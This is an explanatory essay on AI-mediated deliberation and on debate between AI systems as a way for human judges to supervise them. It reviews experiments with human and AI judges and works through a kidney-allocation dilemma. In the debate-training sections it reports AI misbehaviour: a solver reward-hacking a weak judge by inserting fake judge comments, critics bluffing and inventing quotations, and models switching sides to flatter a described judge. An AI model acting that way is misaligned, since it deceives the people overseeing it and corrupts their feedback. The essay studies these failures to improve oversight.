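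In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and treated the results of deliberation as fallible and always open to challenge. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the machine, by contrast, cannot end a session by finding that the members' positions are irreconcilable. It counts as having failed unless it produces an agreement.

Palomo Hernández also thinks the design implicitly assumes a narrow view of deliberation. Members work alone, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The machine takes their preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, while deliberation is supposed to help people work out what their preferences should be. In the experiments, the designers also decided which questions the groups could discuss. Palomo Hernández concedes that this last problem isn't built into the tool, since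 a group could bring its own questions.

Palomo Hernández's criticism that the machine's idea of fairness is utilitarian fits the predecessor, which maximised the average score, better than the later system, which counts rankings. A developer who wants good reference judgments also doesn't need to settle whether DeepMind understood Habermas. The criticism about endings matters more. If every session produces a statement, the existence of a statement is no evidence that the group agreed. Evidence of agreement has to come from how strongly members endorse the statement and from what it leaves out.

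The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the machine removes human relations from deliberation. Trust, empathy and mutual respect come from dealing with other people, and the experiments didn't measure whether members came to respect those they disagreed with. Sætra also fears that people will examine a statement less critically if they assume an AI is neutral, and wants researchers to test whether people judge identical statements differently when an AI rather than a human wrote them.

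A loss of trust would be serious for a school board whose members must keep working together, but less so for a panel of judges who will never meet again. Sætra also argues that friction and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind a disagreement, and this applies to both groups. A judge who reads "waiting is hard" in a group statement may learn less about waiting than one who hears it from someone on dialysis.

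### The developers' reply

Tessler and colleagues answer several of these objections in their 2026 assessment. Their notion of common ground can include settled disagreement, so a session could end with a list of what the group still disputes, which could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The machine only makes proposals within a larger process, so people remain free to reject them.

They accept that digital deliberation may be worse at building trust and empathy, but think how much this matters depends on the purpose. People may need trust to resolve a conflict, but perhaps not to agree on the text of a document. Nobody has established whether personal contact is necessary for a good proposal. Members of the Habermas Machine groups often reported learning about other viewpoints, although this doesn't show that they respected the people who held them.

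The reply is more convincing about what such a machine could do than about the one the team tested. The team reports that the machine's statements took the form "We believe ABC" and that they trained it on what members endorsed. People may endorse an agreeable text more readily than an accurate account of their disagreement. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn more generally that users of AI-assisted deliberation may prefer agreement to productive disagreement, so satisfying them can conflict with deliberating well.

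### Agreeing about what the disagreement is

Political scientists can measure whether people understand each other's reasoning, even when they disagree. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses this measure to argue that the Habermas Machine's results can be interpreted in more than one way. Participants may have considered opposing views and reasoned their way to agreement, or the machine may just have produced wording that everyone could tolerate.

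The relevant idea is meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations bear on the options. Two people who disagree about who should get a kidney have it if they agree on why they disagree. For example, one might say, "I want to allocate kidneys by waiting time because I care most about keeping promises to people in the queue," and the other might reply, "If I cared most about that, I'd want the same, but I care more about years of life."

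The Deliberative Reason Index measures this. Each participant rates a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 of them, and ranks a few policies. For every pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Then:

index = 1 − 2 × average over all pairs of |similarity of ratings − similarity of rankings|

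Suppose two judges have a similarity of −0.5 on considerations and −0.5 on policies. The difference is zero, so they get a perfect score of 1 even though they mostly disagree. Another pair have almost unrelated views on the considerations, at 0.1, but rank the policies almost identically, at 0.9. They score 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. A mediator whose goal was agreement would have succeeded with the second pair, but they might disagree as soon as a case came up that neither had considered.

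Flechtner thinks a test of this type could help show which interpretation of the Habermas Machine's results is correct. The test wouldn't show whether a verdict is right, because the index doesn't assess which considerations matter, and a group of judges could all reason consistently from a prejudice.

### What a grader can use

In the case of the excellent kidney, statement D cannot be used to mark an AI's recommendation right or wrong, whether it picks the 30-year-old or the 64-year-old. Each judge's ranking of the options would be more useful for grading. The Habermas Machine collects rankings of texts instead, and a member may prefer one text to another because it is clearer. To get usable reference judgments, a developer would have to follow any machine-assisted discussion by asking the members directly which patient should get the kidney.

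Sometimes the judges will split, and then a record of their disagreement is more useful than a compromise. It might say that three judges chose the younger patient because of the years of life at stake, that two chose the older because of the wait, and that all five thought the choice would be different if the older patient were about to die. A grader could use this to mark down an AI that treats the question as settled or overlooks the point all five agreed on. Training a reward model only on the judges' choices would discard this information.

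Pol.is already produces something like a map of a disagreement, which *Habermolt* contrasts with distilling a single statement. Tessler and colleagues object that such platforms work from votes on separate short statements and can miss the reasoning behind them. Zaghouani proposes a compromise in which an AI writes a group statement that must include a line naming the unresolved value conflicts, and people must approve the statement before it counts. This design has not yet been tested in an experiment.

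### Whose opinions go missing?

A summary of where people disagree is only useful if it includes everyone's views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well language models summarise large numbers of opinions, using a dataset called DeliberationBank. The dataset contains 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries of various subsets of these opinions.

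Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymakers. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers gave AI judges the same task on 900 of these items and showed them the opinion the human rater had written. The correlation between the AI and human ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities. At 0.4, one set of ratings accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch may come from the human ratings, since only one person annotated each item and people with similar opinions can rate the same summary differently. Even so, a developer couldn't safely replace the human raters with these models.

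The team then trained a small model on the human ratings. Its average correlation was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge. They used it to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, two of the leading models of 2025. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving a model more opinions raised its score up to about 100 opinions, after which scores levelled off.

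To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on the tariff question and about 0.02 on the AI question. The researchers also used software to identify opinions with unusual content, such as one that tariffs restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

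These gaps are small, and they come from the trained model's scores rather than from people. If that model is worse at judging unusual opinions, the true gaps could be larger or smaller. But a gap appeared under two definitions of a minority that had less than 10% overlap.

The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their numbers in its first statements, and more after the critiques. The most obvious reason for the difference is that the models in DeliberationBank only summarised opinions. There was no simulated election in which an ignored person's predicted vote could count against a draft, and nobody could object to the result. Critiques can't be the whole explanation, because the Habermas Machine's statements were already proportional before anyone had written one. Group size probably matters as well, since an unusual opinion is easier to overlook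 among a thousand people than among five.

The two studies also measured different things. The Habermas Machine's team placed each statement on a line between yes and no, while the DeliberationBank team estimated how well a summary captured a particular person's opinion. Nobody has run both systems on the same opinions with the same measure, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the voting and critiques.

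### When agreement is evidence

Agreement does sometimes suggest that a judgment is good. Suppose one of two kidney rules is better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a group of judges has a 60% chance of picking it. If five groups make up their minds independently and all choose the same rule, the chance that they are right is:

0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) ≈ 88%

If all five groups followed a hint from the same mediator, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one group's verdict, and the chance that they had picked the better rule would stay at 60%. If a false belief about survival rates had cut each group's chance of picking the better rule to 40%, five independent groups that agreed would have an 88% chance of being wrong.

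Agreement is most informative when people start from different positions, have the same accurate facts, and reach their verdicts separately. These conditions can conflict, because a shared briefing can tilt every group in the same direction. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving every group the same survival figures and letting each find its own arguments.

By this standard, the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly provides better evidence than a shift in one group would, because several groups' views on prisons and asylum shifted in the same direction. That evidence is limited, though, because the groups shared a mediator and had no expert briefing.

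Agreement among AIs is even weaker evidence, because the AIs may have held similar views before they discussed anything. Flechtner compared the survey answers of people in twelve citizens' assemblies with those of AI agents in groups of five. Before discussion, the average distance between members' answers was 18.8 for the people and about 6.5 for the AIs. Mixing models from different companies raised the AI figure only to about 9.5.

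The calculation above also assumes that one rule is better, which may be impossible to check when judges differ only in how they weigh values. Convergence would then support the more modest conclusion that the verdict doesn't depend on who took part or which argument they heard first. That would still ease Irving and Askell's worry that people might have no stable view to discover. If patients, surgeons and people with no stake in the matter all preferred C after separate discussions, with different mediators or none, a developer would have a much better reason to use C as a grading standard than if a single group of five had approved it.

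## Can a debate between two AIs make a human judge more accurate?

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Unlike a mediator, neither AI looks for a text that everyone can accept. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Debate is a zero-sum game, which means that one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the judge picks debater A with probability p. Then:

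A's expected score = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

B's expected score = 1 − 2p

The two debaters' scores always add up to zero, so neither gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. The scores don't directly reward truth, but in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell hypothesize that the best way to win is to give true and useful answers.

### One line of argument instead of the whole tree

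In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. This person judges the debate, and knows what they enjoy but not much about the destinations. Red proposes Alaska and Blue proposes Bali. Red objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Red has no reply, so Blue wins.

Red could instead have said that Bali is too hot. Blue would have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Red would then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have answered that it's currently January. The possible debates form a tree that branches wherever a debater could have said something else. With only five possible replies at each of six turns, the tree would contain 5⁶ = 15,625 debates.

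The judge reads only one of the objections, but it can stand in for the rest because a skilled Red picks the one most likely to win. If the passport objection fails, objections about the heat, the jet lag and the cost of the flight would probably have failed too.

This inference is only as reliable as Red. If Bali's airport had closed and Red didn't know, the judge would wrongly pick Bali. Irving and Askell accept that poor debaters will produce poor answers, but hope misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy if the two sides are well matched.

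### Checking an argument someone else found

The judge in the holiday example might never have thought of an expedited passport, but can easily check that it solves the problem. The main reason to think debate could help judges answer questions they couldn't answer well alone is that people can often follow an argument they couldn't have come up with, and test whether it is consistent and fits the facts they know.

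Irving and Askell describe an extreme case, a game in which two human debaters see a photo of a dog that the judge can't see. One says it's a dog and the other says it's a cat. The honest player marks a floppy ear, and the liar says that part of it is a pointed cat's ear. The honest player answers that the cat's head would then have to be in a spot where there is only brick. As they argue, the disagreement narrows to smaller areas of the photo. At the end each player can reveal a single pixel, which is the only thing the judge can be sure of. The honest player won most of the informal games.

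However, a judge needs something to check, so a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be useless. The judge also has to understand the question. In an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. Letting the judge ask questions in the next debate fixed the problem.

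Dishonest debaters have another option, which is to build an argument so large that their opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, solve it for some kinds of argument. Suppose Alice says that most of the published papers on a topic support her claim, and puts the share at two thirds. If she is wrong about the majority, at most half of the papers support her, so she has miscounted at least a sixth of all papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one of the papers she counted at random:

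chance that Bob picks a miscounted paper = (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Ten such picks would expose her about 94% of the time. But if Alice had counted only 50 papers out of 99, a single mistake could overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Their proof assumes that the human answers the last small question correctly, so it doesn't protect against errors by the judge.

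### Does debate amplify the judge's faults too?

Suppose a judge in a debate about kidney allocation believes that older patients gain almost nothing from a transplant. An honest debater can correct this mistake if the judge is willing to look at survival figures. But if the judge dismisses any evidence against the belief, the debater who panders to it will win, and developers who trained AIs on this judge's verdicts would teach them to pander more skilfully.

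Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that removes strong judges' biases and improves their reasoning, but makes weak judges' biases worse. If so, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. They say this is only an intuition. The range of ability in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails could be very wide, or even strong judges could fall below the threshold on some questions.

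A weak judge in this sense is one who can't recognise a good correction or won't accept one. A judge who starts out wrong isn't necessarily weak. Experimenters can ask judges what they believe beforehand, but it is harder to tell how well judges will respond to a correction.

### Stories that the judge hadn't read

In the 2018 proposal, debaters helped a limited AI judge classify images by revealing parts of them. Most later experiments used short stories. These were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge verified quotations from it. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

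Michael and others compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Consultancy represents the usual way of training AI on human feedback, where the judge hears only from the system being evaluated.

The early results were poor. According to a short history in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help judges in 2022. A 2023 experiment found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters with non-expert human judges, who reached up to 88% accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed for the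 first time that training models to win debates could raise a judge's accuracy.

These results depended on hiding the story from the judge. A judge who hasn't read it lacks the decisive evidence, which a debater can supply with one good quotation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain must therefore have come from supplying evidence, not from better checking. A 2024 study of AI judges, most of which had the same information as the debaters, had mixed results.

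People who judge a value dilemma are usually more like the judges who can read the passage, because they know all the details of the case from the start. A debater can help them only by adding outside facts or pointing out something they overlooked.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed 121 claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles.

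GPT-4o played both debaters, as well as the consultant in the comparison condition. It had access to relevant sources and cited them. Each session had three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after a session, based on 448 debates and 448 sessions with a consultant.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
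| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The 15.2% figure in the paper's abstract is the gap between mainstream judges' final scores after debate (71.1) and after consultancy (55.9). About half of that gap arose because consultancy made these judges less accurate.

Consultancy did badly because judges tended to believe the consultant. Consultants arguing for the truth changed a mistaken judge's mind 75% of the time, but those arguing for a falsehood still changed a correct judge's mind 51% of the time. In a debate, the judge can compare each argument with an opponent's reply.

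Judges also had a better sense of how much to trust their own verdicts after a debate than after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where being right counts as 1 and being wrong as 0. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335, and lower is better. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after a consultancy.

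The experiment is a weaker test of whether debate overcomes prejudice than it seems. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates, so their general views on COVID-19 can't have misled them much on these claims. Debate's advantage over consultancy also didn't differ reliably between the two groups (p = 0.13) in a model that accounted for each person judging several claims.

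The team also tested AI judges on the COVID-19 claims and on claims about climate change, which no human judged. On COVID-19, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.8%, about the same as people's after a debate. It rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of a human participant and let the debaters see them. But GPT-4o was judging arguments by copies of itself, so it isn't clear that it could judge a stronger debater equally well.

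### Debates about unfamiliar science

The judges' prior beliefs mattered much more in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between a true and a false general claim about the topic, and then between two more specific statements. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again between the specific statements. By design, about half the participants began with the wrong general belief.

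One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some research and gave up. The honest debater brought up Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this, even if they hadn't thought of it when they first answered.

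The study had 507 participants, but its main result comes from the 92 who each judged one debate alone. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct answers) to 57.6% (53). A change this large would be unlikely if debate made no difference (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Another 80 people heard from a consultant instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

There is a less flattering way to get a gain like this. The debate group started out worse than chance, so anything that shook their beliefs would have tended to help. If they had all tossed a coin after reading the debate, about 50% would have been right. The numbers of people who changed their minds show that more than this was going on:

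| | Wrong at first, then switched | Right at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who had read a debate were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. People with a consultant were about equally likely to give up either, but their confidence rose more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

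Accuracy rose more among people who began with the wrong general belief (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than among those who began with the right one (from 61.7% to 70.2%). This is encouraging, because it suggests that people didn't just side with the debater who agreed with them. But each group had fewer than 50 members, neither gain is statistically significant by itself, and the first group was still wrong more often than right.

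The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than the evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy. The two groups started at different levels and finished only nine points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance with so few people. Rahman's study strengthens the evidence for debate, since both studies found that debate helped and consultancy did not, with different topics and different AI models.

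Carro and colleagues tested whether judges learn something from a debate that they can use elsewhere. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions before the debate and 58.4% (plausible range 49% to 67%) on those after it. The researchers think this suggests that the benefit carries over, but the result doesn't establish that because it was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction).

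### What happens when the debaters practise?

The debaters in both studies followed instructions and had not been trained to win. Irving and Askell warned that an experiment like this could mislead, because honest debaters might win only until their opponents learned to lie well. Several experiments in 2026 let AIs practise against a judge, but the judges were also AIs, so the results apply to people only indirectly.

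Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received the remaining share as its reward.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. For example, it inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training.

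With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed almost half of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

The fact that accuracy didn't fall afterwards matters more than the two extra points, because without knowing the correct answers, no one can tell when to stop training.

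These results depended on a strict word limit for the critic. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. The critic was also told to confirm correct solutions, but it stopped doing so because objecting earned it more reward. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. Their debaters gave more accurate answers after training, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

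In a further test, the DeepMind team rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. This suggests that a debater can be able to identify the right solution and still fail to convince a stubborn judge.

### Is there a threshold?

Elasky and colleagues' work on AI judges comes closest to a direct test of the conjecture. In each of five pairings, a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle was correct. In the debate condition, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings and made no difference in the other two.

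Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concluded, after some mathematics problems were added, that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a threshold of capability.

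Five pairings are too few to locate a threshold. The critic could also agree with the solution, which made it more like an independent reviewer than a debater. Under the conjecture, debate should make weak judges worse, but here it had no effect on them.

Other studies found some evidence of harm. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, especially after reading the debate. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates.

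But how much a judge knows isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold the judge is on. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both about 85% accurate before the debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

The threshold may also depend on the rules of the debate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the solver's accuracy. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also found that extra rounds made a judge harder to exploit. But rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because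 the debaters had not been trained to win.

The gains in Carro's and Rahman's experiments suggest that typical online participants are above the threshold for short debates about facts. Neither team measured how well their judges could evaluate arguments, so they couldn't check whether the least skilled judges lost accuracy while the rest gained. Researchers could test this by first having judges assess a separate set of sound and flawed arguments, then comparing how much high and low scorers benefit from debate. Without such a test, a developer who uses debate to collect reference judgments could see average accuracy improve and not notice that some judges are getting worse.

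## Does debate still work on moral questions with no answer key?

The case for debate rests on the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater who lies about a patient's chances of survival has to keep the lie consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. The experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar science gave this claim some support, but the researchers knew in advance which side was false. In a value dilemma, nobody knows which side is false, and perhaps neither is.

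Kenton and colleagues could tell their AI judge to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether the answer to a mathematics problem was correct, but someone judging a debate about who should get a kidney wouldn't know how to follow a similar instruction.

Irving and colleagues wrote that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they wondered whether argument can move people away from a wrong initial moral reaction.

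### What is a lie about values?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, propose defining a lie by what the debater believes. Someone who gives you the wrong train time by mistake hasn't lied. Earlier experiments assigned one debater the wrong answer and treated that debater as the liar, whatever it believed. If lying means defending a position you believe is wrong, a debater can lie about a moral question even when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can then test debate's premise by checking whether debaters win more often when they argue for what they believe.

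The new definition preserves the premise but makes it less useful. The premise links winning to truth in a factual debate, but here it links winning only to sincerity, and a sincere debater may be wrong. A debater who honestly thinks that people over sixty have had their share of medical care will defend that view with conviction. If conviction wins debates, the judge may adopt that prejudice.

It is also unclear whether an AI debater has moral beliefs at all. Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. In a further check with six runs per question, they measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

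H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which the model chose each of the two options, and p₃ is the share in which it refused to choose. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. One differing answer in six runs gives 0.45, and an even three-way split gives the maximum, 1.10. The models' averages ranged from 0.011 to 0.021. One differing answer on each of four of the 145 questions in the final set would produce GPT-4o's average of 0.0124.

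The answers were therefore very stable, but a model could choose the lawful option every time just because such questions resemble text it saw in training. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses this as the "facsimile problem", a term from Haas and colleagues. A language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. Carro and colleagues admit that their measure of belief is relatively weak, so the safest reading of "belief" in their results is "stable answer".

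### Four models debate 145 questions

The team began with 300 subjective questions: 200 moral scenarios from the MoralChoice dataset, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 contentious matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They dropped every question where rewording it changed any model's answer, which left 145.

That makes sense for measuring beliefs, but it probably removed many of the hardest dilemmas, since a model's answers are most likely to vary on those. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas. In one, a judge must decide whether to take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. In another, which is closer to a real dilemma, a teacher sees a student cheat in an exam and knows that the student has had a hard time and needs to pass.

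The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and each had three turns of about 200 words. The only judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, so no humans judged the debates.

In one part of the experiment, a model chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge, written so that the judge would probably reject the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge learned that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Models abandoned their own position far more often after reading the description than when they knew nothing about the judge (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched sides more often when they faced no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they faced one.

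The vindictive judge the models were flattering was fictional. Haiku, the actual judge, had no such personality and had instructions to be objective. Even so, the result is awkward for the theory. Irving and colleagues were reassured that debate forces nobody to lie, because debaters may choose what to argue for and may even agree. Here the models could choose freely, and they often picked the position they had earlier rejected.

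Sincerity did seem to help them win, however. To compare the debaters, the team used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then:

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 was rated 110.7, Claude 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini −88.3. These ratings imply that o3 would beat Gemini about 76% of the time. When each model was rated separately for arguing for and against its own belief, all four rated higher arguing for it. Models were also more persuasive arguing for their beliefs when they had no opponent.

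Carro and colleagues regard this as support for the premise, but the judge may simply have favored answers it already agreed with. On a question about bribery, the debaters and the judge probably all agree from the start, so the sincere debater is also defending the judge's existing view. The judge's consistency fits this explanation. In the simultaneous format, it decided each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side, and on average it chose its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time. Coin tosses would have produced about 58%. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. A better test would compare a debater that believes an answer with one that doesn't, with both defending that answer.

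Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that one debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat wasn't told which was which. It rated the insincere arguments, those against the debater's belief, as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive, picking the insincere argument as the less attacking of the two 46.4% of the time.

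The team suggests that lying takes effort, which leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they aren't sure this applies to AI. Perhaps an unpopular position just needs more defending, whereas few people need statistics to argue against taking bribes. Either way, the argument that scores best for quality may not win the debate.

### Two debaters argue over one kidney

The kidney example shows what a moral debate can and can't do. The candidates are again the 64-year-old who has waited six years and the 30-year-old who has waited one. Suppose the judge cares about both years of life and years of waiting, and chooses the younger patient if:

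a × (extra years of life the younger would gain) > b × (extra years the older has waited)

The weights a and b represent how much a year of each matters to the judge. Blue argues for the younger patient and Red for the older. All the survival figures are invented.

Blue begins with the factual claim that the kidney would add 15 years to the younger patient's life and 8 to the older patient's. The younger patient would gain 7 more years of life, but the older patient has waited 5 years longer. The younger patient should therefore get the kidney unless the judge thinks a year of waiting is worth more than 1.4 years of life.

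Red replies that Blue compared getting this kidney with never getting one, but a 30-year-old will probably get another good offer soon. Allowing for that, this kidney adds only 11 years to the younger patient's life. This claim is factual too, and the judge can check it against records of past offers. The gap falls from 7 years to 3, so the younger patient now wins only if a year of waiting is worth less than 0.6 of a year of life. A judge who values the two equally has to switch to the older patient, without having changed any values, while one who thinks a year of waiting is worth half a year of life stays with the younger patient.

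Next, Red tries to expose an inconsistency in the judge's views. The judge has said that patients whose lives are shortened by poverty shouldn't lose priority for it, so Red asks why a short life expectancy should count against someone when the cause is age. The judge can't look up the answer in any record, but can see the tension and has to respond to it. Blue replies that everyone who lives long enough is young once and old once, so a rule about age, unlike one that penalised poverty, can treat people equally over a lifetime. The judge may accept this or decide to give life expectancy less weight. Either way, the judge's views become more consistent, but Red hasn't shown which patient should get the kidney.

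Finally, Red says that the older patient has kept faith with the queue through six years of dialysis, and Blue says that the younger patient has barely begun to live. The judge knew both facts before the debate started, so Red and Blue are only arguing for different weightings. If Red's phrase moves the judge more, and the judge raises the value of a year of waiting from 0.5 to 0.7 of a year of life, the older patient gets the kidney, even though nobody can point to a mistake that the debate corrected.

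The premise about lying applies to the first two kinds of move. If Blue invents a survival figure, Red can refute it. If Red misdescribes what the judge said about poverty, the judge can notice. But if Red insists, without believing it, that waiting matters more than life, Blue has no false statement to expose. Debate can therefore help with a moral question when the verdict depends on a fact or on a conflict between the judge's existing views, but otherwise it can only persuade. The boundary is blurred, since a vivid account of dialysis may persuade a healthy judge partly by telling them something new. It is still worth looking for, because many moral disagreements contain a lot of factual disagreement.

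Value dilemmas also challenge the assumption that one line of argument can stand in for all the others. In the holiday debate, the passport objection disappeared once Blue mentioned the expedited service, but in the kidney debate, the older patient's six years of waiting still count even if Blue is right about everything else. Irving and colleagues partly address this by letting one debater state an overall summary and the other challenge any part of it. They say this works when the considerations combine simply, such as by addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. The formula above uses addition, but few people's values combine so simply.

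They also wanted judges to reward debaters who admit that a question can't be settled and successfully explain why. In the kidney debate, the most honest answer might be that it depends on whether a year of waiting is worth more than 0.6 of a year of life. A developer could learn more from that answer than from a verdict for either patient. The debaters in the 2025 experiment could not have given it, because their instructions forbade them to concede or abandon their side.

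### Is a settled verdict the right one?

Perhaps debates about values don't need an answer key. A debate that presents the best arguments on both sides could be a practical way to get closer to the reflective equilibrium described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. On this view, the judge's stable final verdict is the goal, rather than evidence about some further moral fact.

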